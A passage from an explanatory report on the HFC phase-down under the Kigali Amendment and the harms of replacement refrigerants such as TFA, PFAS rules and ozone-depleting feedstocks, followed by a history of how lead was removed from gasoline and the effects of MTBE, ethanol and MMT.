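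The technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 to 1.69 billion, according to allAfrica (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57% of the estimate. An earlier version of the estimate, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), was slightly higher and included at least $702 million for HFCs and at least $451 million for ending HCFC use, which most developing countries must do by 2030.

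Donors thought the panel's figures were too high. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) records that Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted estimates that reflected actual consumption. The panel had calculated cuts from the baseline, which is above current use for many countries. It had also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Amendment would join, and accepted that this was optimistic. Australia and the United States pointed out that the previous round had provided far more money than countries needed.

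China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their costs were growing. Small countries said they have to train technicians and customs officers and keep records however little gas they use, so their costs per tonne are high. EIA's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* argued that even the panel's lower estimate left out expenses such as collecting and destroying old refrigerants.

The unspent $335 million supports the donors' view that money has not been the main limit so far. The Fund has approved first plans for 91 countries, totaling $174.5 million, a small fraction of what the panel expected HFC work to cost over the next three years. But unspent money can also mean that projects were slow to start. EIA called it a sign of "missed opportunities" in a briefing quoted by Refindustry, a trade news site. The smaller sum will matter most if many countries need to convert factories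 before 2030, because a factory that stays with HFCs will be harder to bring under the later caps.

### Laws in the main markets

The United States passed an HFC law in 2020, two years before it ratified the Amendment. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act cuts national production and consumption by 85% by 2036, in the same steps as the treaty. The EPA added separate rules that limit the GWP of refrigerants in new equipment. On 21 May 2026 the Trump administration moved to delay the deadlines in those rules for grocery stores, air-conditioning companies, chip factories and refrigerated transport, according to *Mid-day Briefing* (2026), a news digest summarising a *New York Times* report. The White House said the change would save businesses and households more than $2.4 billion.

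Delaying the equipment rules lets companies install more machines that need high-GWP gas just before the national cap falls to 30% of the baseline in 2029. The delay does not raise the cap, so owners would then compete for a smaller supply. Only Congress can change the cap, and it could come under pressure to relax the law.

The EU has gone further than the Amendment requires. It began regulating fluorinated gases in 2006 and introduced falling HFC quotas in 2015. A 2024 law reduces the quotas to zero by 2050, whereas the Amendment would let the EU keep 15% of its baseline.

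China, the largest HFC producer, joined the Amendment in 2021 and banned HCFC-22 plants from venting HFC-23 that September. It has issued yearly quotas for making, using and importing HFCs since 2024. Given the HFC-23 measurements, enforcement in China is a more pressing question than the wording of its rules.

India has told its authorities to stop approving new HFC production capacity after 31 December 2027, the day before its freeze begins, according to The Indian Express' *No new clearances for HFC production in India after 2027*. Companies that get approval for new capacity before then would have to pay for any later conversion themselves, because the Multilateral Fund does not cover capacity that India added after 1 January 2024.

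### Illegal trade

Quotas raise the price of HFCs, which makes smuggling profitable. Drawing partly on an undercover investigation in Romania, EIA estimated in *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021) that illegal HFCs in Europe, where quotas tightened first, could amount to 20 to 30% of the legal trade. Such estimates are uncertain because investigators see only part of the market.

There is less evidence from developing countries. Civil-society groups told the Kigali meeting that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants put technicians at risk across Africa, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. For example, a flammable gas in a cylinder labelled as HFC-134a can cause a fire during a repair. The groups did not estimate the amount of these refrigerants. They also cited a 2020 study by CLASP and the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development,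 which found exporters selling inefficient air conditioners with obsolete refrigerants in ten African markets. Such sales are often legal, but they add to the bank of old refrigerants and the demand for them.

Smuggling also distorts the consumption figures. If the producing country records an export and the importing country never records the import, neither country's reported consumption includes the gas. But the gas counts toward the producing country's reported production, so smuggling alone cannot explain why reported world production also fell in 2024.

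African countries proposed that the Secretariat study ways to stop illegal trade and look into free licensing software for customs offices. Canada, the EU and three other members made a similar proposal on licences and data. Negotiators in Kigali could not agree, even on voluntary tools, and postponed the matter until 2027.

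## What harms come with the replacements for HFCs?

The main replacements for HFCs warm the climate less than the gases they replace, but each has drawbacks. Propane and isobutane are flammable, ammonia is toxic, and carbon dioxide systems need high pressure and are less efficient in hot weather. HFC-32 is still a greenhouse gas. HFOs cause almost no direct warming, but some of them turn into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water, and making many of them releases some of the ozone-depleting chemicals used as ingredients. In most uses, these harms are smaller than the warming avoided. The balance is least certain for HFO-1234yf, the usual refrigerant in new cars, because nobody has a practical way to remove TFA from the environment.

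### Propane, isobutane, ammonia and carbon dioxide

Propane and isobutane are efficient refrigerants with very low GWPs, but air can catch fire once it contains about 38 grams of propane per cubic metre. Safety standards therefore limit how much refrigerant an appliance can hold. The International Electrotechnical Commission, whose standards many countries adapt, allows about 150 g in a household refrigerator, enough to make four cubic metres of air flammable. In 2019 it raised the limit for shop display cabinets from 150 g to about 500 g of propane. In 2022 it allowed up to about 1 kg in some air conditioners, but required extra safety features and set lower limits for small rooms. National building codes can be stricter.

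A household refrigerator usually needs less than 100 g of isobutane, so the limit hardly affects it, but a room air conditioner needs several hundred grams of propane. If 500 g leaked into a closed room of 25 cubic metres and mixed evenly, the air would contain 20 g per cubic metre, about half the flammable level. But propane is heavier than air and can collect near the floor, so manufacturers may need to add leak sensors, fans or shut-off valves.

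Repairs also carry risks. TEAP, the Protocol's panel of technical experts, says in its *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) that technicians need explosion-proof tools and training in ventilation and leak detection. Many countries have too few trained technicians and enforce their safety standards unevenly. TEAP also mentions anecdotal reports from Asia of spray foams that contain hydrocarbons, with no clear safety measures.

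Ammonia has a GWP of zero and is a very efficient refrigerant, but breathing it can be fatal. Its strong smell warns people of small leaks. Engineers usually keep it in a separate machine room and pump a safer fluid to the place that needs cooling. This arrangement suits cold stores and food factories, which have trained staff, better than homes. Ammonia also corrodes copper, so an owner cannot simply put it into an existing air conditioner.

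Carbon dioxide does not burn, but above 31 °C it cannot condense at any pressure. On hot days, the refrigeration system has to cool it as a dense gas at around 100 times normal air pressure, and the compressor uses more electricity. TEAP reports that carbon dioxide is the leading replacement for R-404A in commercial refrigeration, particularly in cooler regions such as Europe. Elsewhere, companies use it alongside propane and mildly flammable fluorinated gases.

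Carbon dioxide can still be the better choice in a warm country if the old system leaks heavily. Suppose a supermarket's equipment holds 100 kg of R-404A, leaks 15% of it a year and uses 500,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The leaks cause as much warming as about 59 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. On a grid that emits half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a carbon dioxide system could use about 23% more electricity before it caused more warming than the old one.

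### HFC-32

HFC-32 is replacing R-410A in room air conditioners. It burns weakly, and igniting it takes about eight times as much in the air as igniting propane, so standards allow larger charges of HFC-32 than of propane. Its GWP is about a third of R-410A's, so the climate benefit would disappear if three times as many machines each leaked the same amount. That could happen in countries where few people have air conditioning yet.

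An air conditioner that leaks 1 kg of HFC-32 over its life adds 0.68 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, and propane would cut this almost to zero. The advantage would disappear if the propane model used about 9% more electricity than the home unit in the earlier example, whose power caused 7.5 tonnes of emissions. Propane models can be as efficient as HFC-32 models, so the obstacles are mainly charge limits, liability for fires and the shortage of trained technicians.

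### How HFO-1234yf becomes TFA

Car makers adopted HFO-1234yf because it works in nearly the same equipment as HFC-134a. HFO-1234yf is mildly flammable, and burning it can form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive poison. In 2012 the German car maker Daimler reported that the gas had caught fire on hot engines in its tests. The European Commission's research centre reviewed the evidence in 2014 and found no serious risk.

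The larger concern is what happens after the gas leaks. Hydroxyl attacks the double bond, and reactions with oxygen split the molecule into trifluoroacetyl fluoride (CF₃CFO) and formaldehyde. Water in clouds then turns the first of these into TFA:

CF₃CFO + H₂O → CF₃COOH + HF

Nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf ends up as TFA. HFC-134a can form the same intermediate, but most of its molecules break apart between the two carbon atoms first, and only about 7 to 20% become TFA. The amount of TFA from each kilogram of gas is

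TFA formed = share of molecules that become TFA × (114 ÷ molecular mass of the gas)

| Gas | Share that becomes TFA | TFA per kilogram of gas |
|---|---|---|
| HFO-1234yf | about 100% | about 1 kg |
| HFC-134a | 7 to 20% | 0.08 to 0.22 kg |
| HFC-32 | none | none |

Replacing HFC-134a with the same amount of HFO-1234yf produces 4 to 13 times as much TFA. More of this TFA also falls in rain over the region where the gas leaked, because HFO-1234yf lasts only days or weeks, while HFC-134a spreads around the world before it breaks down. Some HFOs produce less TFA. Companies use HFO-1234ze in foams and large chillers, and less than a tenth of its molecules become TFA.

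Some new refrigerants mix these gases. R-454B, which has replaced R-410A in many American air conditioners, is about 69% HFC-32 and 31% HFO-1234yf. Its GWP is about 465, lower than HFC-32's, but each kilogram that leaks forms about 0.31 kg of TFA.

### TFA levels and toxicity

TFA concentrations are rising. When the chemist Thomas Cahill returned to streams in northern California after 23 years, he found about six times as much TFA on average. Finnian Freeling and colleagues analysed 1,187 samples of rain and snow from eight sites in Germany in 2018 and 2019. The average, weighted by rainfall, was 0.335 micrograms per litre, and they estimated that 68 tonnes of TFA fell on the country in a year.

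Some pesticides and medicines also break down into TFA, and factories discharge it directly. In farming areas, pesticides can contribute much of the TFA in groundwater. A rising concentration in a river therefore does not show how much of the TFA came from HFOs, though refrigerants and similar gases are probably the main source in rain.

Government agencies disagree about how much TFA people can safely drink. In 2020 Germany's environment agency set a health guideline of 60 micrograms per litre, based on a long-term study of rats. In 2023 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, derived a value of 2.2 micrograms per litre. It assumed that TFA acts like perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a well-studied toxic chemical, but is much weaker. The average concentration in German rain was far below both values. Another sixfold rise would bring it to about 2 micrograms per litre, close to the Dutch value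 but a thirtieth of the German one.

In 2025 Germany proposed that the EU classify TFA as presumed to harm human reproduction, after rabbits given high doses during pregnancy had young with malformed eyes. Those doses were far higher than people get from water. WMO's 2018 ozone assessment reported increased confidence that TFA from refrigerants would not harm the environment over the next few decades, but called for periodic re-evaluation.

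A few decades may be too short to judge a substance that does not break down. Concentrations can keep rising as long as emissions continue, and ordinary carbon filters remove little TFA from drinking water. If TFA proved more harmful than expected, banning HFOs would stop more from forming but would not remove what was already in the environment.

### The proposed EU restriction on PFAS

TFA and many refrigerants belong to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a class of more than 10,000 persistent fluorinated chemicals. The usual definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, includes almost any molecule with a CF3 or CF2 group whose carbon has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. That covers HFO-1234yf, HFC-134a and HFC-125 but not HFC-32. But definitions differ. TEAP notes that Maine's law covers most commercial HFCs and HFOs, while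 Delaware's is based on five PFAS known to be toxic.

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS in 2023. ECHA (2026), a set of slides from June, reports that the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee confirmed the hazards of PFAS and found existing controls insufficient. If the EU exempts any uses, the committee wants extra measures to reduce emissions from those uses, such as labelling and instructions for safe disposal.

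The agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. The committee supported a ban with exemptions for specific uses, according to an ECHA statement quoted in ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026). The committee had too little information to judge the costs and benefits of the extra measures that the risk committee wanted.

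The opinion is advice and does not yet restrict any refrigerant. *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the European Commission now has to draft a binding rule, on which member states will vote. The committee considered 18 months a generally suitable transition period but left the final list of exemptions open. Refrigeration is not among the eight sectors it set aside for later assessment. For refrigerants, the main unsettled points are which equipment will be exempt and for how long. The 2023 proposal included an exemption for buildings where safety codes forbid the alternatives, so rules on flammable gases could determine how much PFAS refrigerant remains in use.

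Environmental groups want the restriction to cover refrigerants wherever alternatives exist. In EIA's *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’* (2026), the campaigner Clare Perry called fluorinated gases "part of the PFAS crisis" and warned against trading one global disaster for another. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, helped commission a study of the EU's existing rules. According to EEB's *Overlap is not duplication*, those rules still allow the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS gases a year. The EU's HFC quotas are set in CO₂-equivalent and do not limit HFOs, so they do little to prevent TFA. If all 40,000 tonnes were HFO-1234yf and eventually leaked, they would form about the same mass of TFA. The actual amount would be lower because the total includes other gases and technicians recover some refrigerant.

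Producers favour tighter limits on leaks. EFCTC's *An Update on Fluorocarbons* (2026) describes an industry-commissioned study that compared a ban with continued use under maximum leak rates and higher recovery targets, and found continued use the most proportionate option. Another report in the newsletter estimated that new rules could cut refrigerant emissions from car air conditioning by 60% between 2021 and 2050. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015 and which makes HFO-1234yf, supports car makers who want a longer transition, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026).

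Leak limits would reduce TFA because the gas has to escape before it can form the acid. But a 60% cut in leaks would only slow the build-up, not stop it. A car that leaked 60% less HFO-1234yf would still produce more TFA than one that leaked the original amount of HFC-134a. Leak limits would also depend on repair shops and scrapyards recovering the gas, which is harder to check than sales of new refrigerant.

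The Protocol's technical panel, TEAP, objects to treating all PFAS alike. *MOP 37 Highlights* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) records its warning that people had wrongly attributed the properties of PFOA and a similar chemical to refrigerants. PFOA accumulates in the body and is toxic at very low concentrations, and neither property has been established for TFA. But the proposed restriction is also based on persistence, and the panel does not dispute that TFA persists. The panel also told governments that uncertainty about PFAS rules could slow the HFC phase-down. By May 2026, according to TEAP, some manufacturers and users had reported delaying investments because they feared a ban.

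### Ozone-depleting feedstocks

HFOs do not deplete ozone, but their production can involve chemicals that do. One common route to HFO-1234yf joins carbon tetrachloride to ethylene and then replaces chlorine with fluorine in several steps. Carbon tetrachloride has an ODP of 1.1, higher than that of CFC-11. Its use as a feedstock grew by 4 to 5% a year between 2014 and 2024, mainly because production of HFOs and related chlorine-containing gases rose.

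The April study mentioned earlier, *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), applied the 3.6% loss rate to most feedstocks and 4.3% to carbon tetrachloride. The 3.6% rate combines losses of 2.5% during manufacture, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when factories turn the feedstock into other products. An earlier comparison of air measurements with reported production had given a similar loss rate of 2 to 4%.

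The researchers then projected the use of each feedstock. They assumed, for example, that carbon tetrachloride production would grow by 4% a year until 2034 and then stay level. They used a model of the atmosphere to calculate future concentrations from the resulting emissions and each gas's lifetime. They converted these concentrations into the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, and counted the ozone layer over the middle latitudes as recovered when that amount returned to its 1980 level.

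| Share of feedstock lost | Emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes of CFC-11-equivalent) | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6%, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 63 | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

The seven-year delay has an uncertainty range of 6 to 11 years. If all feedstock use kept growing at its recent rate until 2050, the average delay would be well above ten years. The extra emissions would equal about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050.

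HFOs cause only part of this delay. Carbon tetrachloride contributes the most, but the study also covers feedstocks for plastics, pesticides and medicines. Making HFCs also releases feedstocks, since around 30% of CFC-113 production is used to make HFC-134a. The HFC phase-down will reduce those emissions, but HFO production adds others, and Reimann and colleagues do not calculate the net effect of switching.

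Their loss rate of 4.3% can be used to estimate the harm from a single gas, HFO-1234yf. Making a kilogram of it by the ethylene route takes 1.35 kg of carbon tetrachloride, even with no waste. If 4.3% of that escapes, the 58 g lost would destroy as much ozone as 64 g of CFC-11 and warm the climate as much as about 130 kg of carbon dioxide. HFO-1234yf would then have an effective ODP of 0.064, slightly higher than HCFC-22's. At a loss rate of 0.5%, its effective ODP would be only 0.007. The 4.3% rate is a world average for all uses of carbon tetrachloride, so a well-run HFO plant may do far less damage.

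European producers say that such plants already exist. EFCTC's *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026) cites reported losses of 0.03% from feedstock use in the EU in 2024. It also argues that scientists may have overestimated losses of the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane because the oceans now release some of it. But the EU accounts for less than 5% of the world's feedstock production and use, so low losses there hardly change the global total. If the European figure is accurate, factories can keep losses far below 3.6%, which strengthens the case for limits.

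### HFC-23 formed from HFOs

Some HFOs also form a little HFC-23 when hydroxyl or ozone breaks them down. The Protocol's scientific panel put the upper limit on HFC-23 formed from HFCs, HFOs and their chlorine-containing relatives at 215 tonnes a year, half its previous limit, according to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025). That is equivalent to about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 0.2% of the warming emissions from all HFCs and similar gases. EFCTC estimates that HFOs and their chlorine-containing relatives formed less than 17 tonnes in 2022. The amount could grow with HFO use, but at present it is not a strong reason to prefer HFCs.

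### Which replacements are better than HFCs?

| Use | Main replacement | Compared with the HFC |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | Isobutane | Clearly better, with a small fire risk |
| Room air conditioners | HFC-32 or propane | HFC-32 is better; propane is better still where it is safe to install and repair |
| Supermarkets | Carbon dioxide, or propane in small cabinets | Better, though carbon dioxide needs efficient designs in hot places |
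| Cold stores and food factories | Ammonia or carbon dioxide | Better where trained staff run the equipment |
| Cars | HFO-1234yf | Much better for the climate, worse for TFA |
| Insulating foam | Pentane or HFOs | Better; pentane avoids TFA but needs fire precautions |
| Asthma inhalers | HFC-152a or HFO-1234ze | Better for the climate, once regulators approve each product |

The trade-off is hardest in cars. A car loses 1.4 kg of HFC-134a over its life, which is equivalent to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and forms 0.1 to 0.3 kg of TFA. Losing the same amount of HFO-1234yf causes almost no direct warming but forms about 1.4 kg of TFA. Carbon tetrachloride that escapes during the production of that much HFO-1234yf could add the equivalent of as much as 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so most of the climate benefit remains. Most of the HFC-134a is gone from the air within a few decades, while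 TFA stays in the environment. At today's concentrations, the climate benefit probably outweighs the known risk from TFA. Some car makers have used carbon dioxide as the refrigerant, which avoids both harms if the system is efficient enough.

Foams made with fluorinated gases often insulate better than those made without them. Water-blown foam, which uses carbon dioxide formed inside the plastic, is cheap but can crumble or stick poorly, and it is not efficient enough for most household refrigerators. TEAP estimates that alternatives without fluorocarbons have replaced about 80% of the HCFC-141b that developing countries used in foams, so only part of the market needs HFOs.

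Inhalers use little gas and patients depend on them, so a fluorinated propellant is easier to justify in inhalers. HFC-152a has a GWP of 124, about 91% lower than HFC-134a's, and falls outside the usual definition of PFAS. The first inhaler with a lower-GWP propellant is on sale in the United Kingdom. TEAP warns that small manufacturers in poorer countries may struggle to switch without licences and money for new production lines.

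## What replaced lead in gasoline, and what harm did the replacements do?

Refiners replaced the lead in gasoline mainly by processing crude oil differently, and partly by adding ethers, alcohol or a manganese compound. Lead had been the cheapest way to stop engines from knocking, but removing most of it cost American refiners only about 2 cents per gallon of leaded fuel. The replacements could raise benzene emissions from cars without catalytic converters, and the ether MTBE got into drinking water. On the available evidence, these harms were much smaller than lead's damage to health. Small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel because no unleaded fuel has yet been accepted across the fleet.

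### Knock, octane and tetraethyllead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. The flame should spread smoothly across the cylinder. As it spreads, it squeezes and heats the mixture it has not reached, and if that mixture gets hot enough it ignites all at once. The jump in pressure makes a metallic knock and can eventually break a piston. Knock therefore limits how far an engine can compress its fuel, and compression largely determines how much work the engine gets out of it. In an idealised engine,

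efficiency = 1 − r^(−0.4)

where r is the compression ratio. Raising r from 6 to 9 lifts the efficiency from 51% to 58%. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but they also gain from higher compression.

A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. Testers compare the fuel with mixtures of isooctane, which has a rating of 100, and heptane, which has a rating of 0. A fuel that knocks like a mixture of 87% isooctane and 13% heptane has a rating of 87. The "motor" test runs the engine faster and hotter than the "research" test, and American pumps show the average of the two ratings.

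In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tiny amounts of tetraethyllead, Pb(C₂H₅)₄, prevented knock. The compound breaks down in the hot cylinder into fine particles of lead oxide, which remove the reactive fragments that set off early ignition. Ethanol also worked, but it had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel. With tetraethyllead, about 3 grams of lead was enough for a gallon of gasoline, which weighs about 2,800 grams. Refineries needed no new equipment to add it. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, but sales soon resumed. Within a few years nearly all gasoline contained lead, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

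Lead would have built up inside the engine, so companies also added ethylene dibromide, which helped carry the lead out through the exhaust. Ethylene dibromide is a suspected carcinogen.

### Catalytic converters

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 called for cuts of about 90% in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars. The government later relaxed the timetable, but the limits for 1975 cars were still strict enough that most manufacturers fitted catalytic converters. A converter is a ceramic honeycomb with a thin coating of platinum and similar metals. Exhaust gases react on the metal surface without using it up. Two of the main reactions are

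2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

Hydrocarbons also burn to carbon dioxide and water. The first catalytic converters removed only carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Later "three-way" models also removed nitrogen oxides.

Lead from the exhaust settles on the metal in a catalytic converter, covers the places where the reactions happen and clogs the pores around them. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA's analysis of its lead limits (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), reported that lead poisoning of a three-way converter raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500%, carbon monoxide by 300% and nitrogen oxides by 100%.

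Cars with converters therefore needed unleaded fuel, regardless of whether regulators considered lead a health risk. In January 1973 the EPA required larger filling stations to offer an unleaded grade from mid-1974, to protect the converters. It issued its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline that December, but additive makers fought them in court until 1976. General Motors had owned part of Ethyl Corporation, the main seller of tetraethyllead, until 1962, but a decade later it was building cars that needed unleaded fuel.

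While both fuels were on sale, some drivers put leaded gasoline in vehicles that should have used unleaded. In a 1983 survey, the EPA found leaded fuel in about 15.5% of those vehicles. Unleaded regular cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make, but filling stations charged about 7 cents more for it. Schwartz and colleagues considered stricter enforcement. Extending annual inspections to the rest of the country would have cost about $650 million a year, and even perfect enforcement would have cut lead emissions by at most 30%, because most buyers of leaded gasoline were using it legally.

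### Where refiners found octane

Refiners already had several ways to make high-octane fuel. The most important was reforming, which rearranges low-octane molecules into ring-shaped ones called aromatics. Heptane, for example, can become toluene:

C₇H₁₆ → C₆H₅CH₃ + 4H₂

Heptane has an octane rating of 0, and toluene's is above 100. Running a reformer harder raises the gasoline's octane rating but yields less gasoline from each barrel, so the last few octane points are the most expensive. Isomerisation rearranges straight molecules into branched ones, which resist knock better. Alkylation joins two small molecules into a larger branched one, such as isooctane.

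Refiners could also buy additives that raise octane. MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) comes from methanol and isobutylene, a refinery gas. MMT (methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl) works in small doses, much as lead does. The ratings below are typical averages of the research and motor octane values for each component when blended into gasoline.

| Octane source | Typical rating | Main drawback |
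|---|---|---|
| Reforming | 90 to 96 | Adds benzene and other aromatics; less gasoline per barrel |
| Isomerisation | 80 to 88 | Product evaporates easily; limited octane |
| Alkylation | 92 to 95 | Needs a strong acid and suitable refinery gases |
| MTBE | about 110 | Dissolves in groundwater |
| Ethanol | about 115 | A third less energy per litre; needs farmland |
| MMT | Adds about 1 point at permitted doses | Leaves manganese deposits |

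### The cost of the US phase-down

On 4 March 1985, EPA announced that it would cut the limit on lead from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 that July and to 0.10 in January 1986 (EPA 1985). To estimate the cost, Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of American refineries that calculated the cheapest way to meet demand for gasoline and other fuels. They ran it with the old and new limits and took the difference in cost. An optimistic assumption about refineries would lower the cost in both runs, so it would have little effect on the difference.

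The estimated cost for 1986 was $608 million in 1983 dollars. That is about 2 cents a gallon over expected sales of roughly 30 billion gallons of leaded gasoline, or 0.6 cents a gallon over all gasoline. Some critics argued that the 7-cent gap between leaded and unleaded prices at the pump showed that the model underestimated the cost. But refiners told the EPA that their costs for the two fuels differed by about 2 cents, and wholesale prices differed by only 1 to 4 cents, so most of the gap came from how filling stations set their prices.

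| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Million 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Refining cost | −608 |
| Children's medical care and special education | 600 |
| Less pollution from ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |

The blood-pressure studies were so new that the EPA did not rely on them. Even without them, the benefits were about three times the cost. Leaded fuel corrodes engine parts, so savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes alone exceeded the cost of refining.

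Refineries differed widely in how easily they could raise octane, so from late 1982 the EPA let them trade lead rights. When the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon, a refinery could use 1.20 if it bought the difference from another that had used only 1.00. By the second quarter of 1984, about 73% of refiners were taking part, and they traded 14% of all the lead. In 1985 the EPA also let refineries bank unused rights for the next two years. A refinery that made 5 million gallons at 0.90 grams per gallon while the limit was 1.10 could bank a million grams. Schwartz and colleagues expected banking to save about $200 million by the end of 1987.

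Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimated that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules that did not allow them. They also found that banking brought the environmental gains sooner, because refineries cut lead early to save rights.

Trading also made the limits easier to accept. The Reagan administration had first planned to loosen the lead rules. According to *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics, refiners that had already invested in making unleaded octane stood to lose if competitors avoided the same expense. Small refineries that could not afford new equipment were able to buy lead rights from them instead. Like DuPont with CFCs, the refiners that had prepared for the restriction had a commercial reason to support it.

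### Benzene

Gasoline contains benzene, which causes leukaemia, and engines produce more of it by stripping side groups from toluene and other aromatics. Replacing lead with reformed gasoline, which is rich in aromatics, could therefore increase people's exposure to benzene. Aromatics rose from roughly a fifth of American gasoline to about a third by 1990.

The effect of the extra aromatics on benzene emissions depended on whether cars had working catalytic converters. If the aromatics raised benzene's share of exhaust hydrocarbons by half, a car without a converter would emit 50% more benzene. But a lead-poisoned converter lets through six times as many hydrocarbons as a working one, so a car whose converter survived because of the switch to unleaded gasoline would emit 75% less benzene than if lead had poisoned it. Schwartz and colleagues therefore expected the 1985 lead limits to reduce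 American benzene emissions.

Countries that removed lead while most of their cars still had no catalytic converters got the added benzene without the benefit of converters. They could limit the increase by capping benzene and aromatics in the fuel, or by choosing other octane sources. The European Union lowered its limit on benzene in gasoline from 5% to 1% in 2000. The United States limited benzene to 1% in the cleaner-burning gasoline it required in its smoggiest cities from 1995, and to an average of 0.62% in nearly all gasoline from 2011. Refiners could have met such limits earlier, at some cost, so the added benzene was avoidable.

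Drivers and filling-station workers also breathe benzene that evaporates from fuel. Lowering the fuel's benzene content reduces this exposure, as do nozzles and tanks that capture vapour, but a catalytic converter does not.

### MTBE and ethanol

American refiners began adding MTBE in 1979 to replace some of the octane that lead had provided. Its use grew much faster after the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which required cleaner-burning gasoline to contain 2% oxygen by weight. A blend with about 11% MTBE met the requirement, and most refiners outside the Midwest found MTBE cheaper or easier to handle than ethanol. Much of the MTBE that later reached groundwater had therefore been added to meet smog rules rather than to replace lead.

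Hundreds of thousands of underground fuel tanks in the United States have leaked. Most gasoline components dissolve poorly in water and bind to soil, so they tend to stay close to the leak, but MTBE spreads farther because it dissolves readily, moves at nearly the speed of the groundwater and breaks down slowly. People can taste or smell it in water at around 20 to 40 micrograms per litre. A litre of gasoline with 11% MTBE contains about 81 grams of it, enough to bring 4 million litres of water to 20 micrograms per litre if all of it dissolved.

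In 1996 Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles, shut two groups of wells that had supplied about half its drinking water. Testers had found up to 610 micrograms of MTBE per litre in one group and 86 in the other. The city bought water from elsewhere, and oil companies later paid for treatment equipment. The city did not bring its main well field back into use until late 2010.

An expert panel appointed by the EPA reported in 1999 that 5 to 10% of drinking-water supplies in areas that used a lot of these additives contained detectable MTBE. Only about 1% exceeded 20 micrograms per litre. Very high doses caused tumours in rats and mice, but researchers have not established that MTBE in drinking water causes cancer in people. The main proven harm was that MTBE made water supplies unpleasant to drink and expensive to clean.

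Regulators had some warning about MTBE. In 1986 scientists working for the state of Maine described MTBE in wells there and recommended either banning it from gasoline or storing it in double-walled tanks. The oxygen requirement, introduced four years later, included neither safeguard. California announced a ban in 1999 but postponed it by a year, to the end of 2003, to give refiners time to arrange enough ethanol. More than 20 states eventually restricted MTBE. In 2005 Congress repealed the oxygen requirement and ordered fuel suppliers to use more renewable fuel. American refiners had almost stopped using MTBE by the end of 2006, but many other countries still use it.

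Ethanol took its place and now makes up about 10% of American gasoline. It breaks down quickly in groundwater, but the microbes that consume it use up oxygen, which can let benzene from the same leak travel further. Small amounts of ethanol also make gasoline evaporate more easily, which can add to smog. The larger dispute is over whether ethanol made from maize, the source of most American ethanol, causes less warming than gasoline. Some government-funded studies find that it causes around 40% less. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it causes at least as much, and probably 24% more, when they included the effects of ploughing new land and using more fertiliser. The difference depends mainly on how much new cropland each study attributes to ethanol.

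### MMT

MMT, a manganese compound, was the closest substitute for tetraethyllead, and Ethyl Corporation sold both. Manganese is an essential nutrient, and small amounts in food are harmless, but workers who breathe large amounts for years can develop tremors and other symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. The dispute is over whether the much lower levels in city air do any damage, especially to children.

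In the United States, an additive maker needs the EPA's permission to sell a new additive for unleaded fuel. The EPA refused permission for MMT several times. By the early 1990s it accepted that MMT would not make cars fail their emissions limits, but it still refused because it was uncertain about the additive's health effects. A federal court overturned that decision in 1995 because the section of the law on permits let the EPA consider only whether an additive would harm emission controls. The EPA could have restricted MMT under another section, but it would have had to show that the additive endangered health.

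Canada had used MMT since the 1970s. In 1997 it banned importing MMT or trading it between provinces, partly because car makers complained that manganese deposits interfered with their emission controls. Ethyl claimed US$251 million in damages under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 1998 Canada lifted the ban, paid the company US$13 million and said it had no evidence that MMT harmed health at the levels in use. Refiners later voluntarily stopped most use of MMT.

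Measurements in Toronto in the 1990s found that people typically breathed less than 0.01 micrograms of manganese per cubic metre in fine particles. The EPA considers 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre safe for a lifetime. Widespread poisoning is therefore unlikely, but subtle effects are still possible, and such effects took decades to establish for lead. The European Union limited manganese in fuel to 2 milligrams per litre from 2014, which is low enough to make the manganese additive MMT of little use.

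### How the harms compare with lead's

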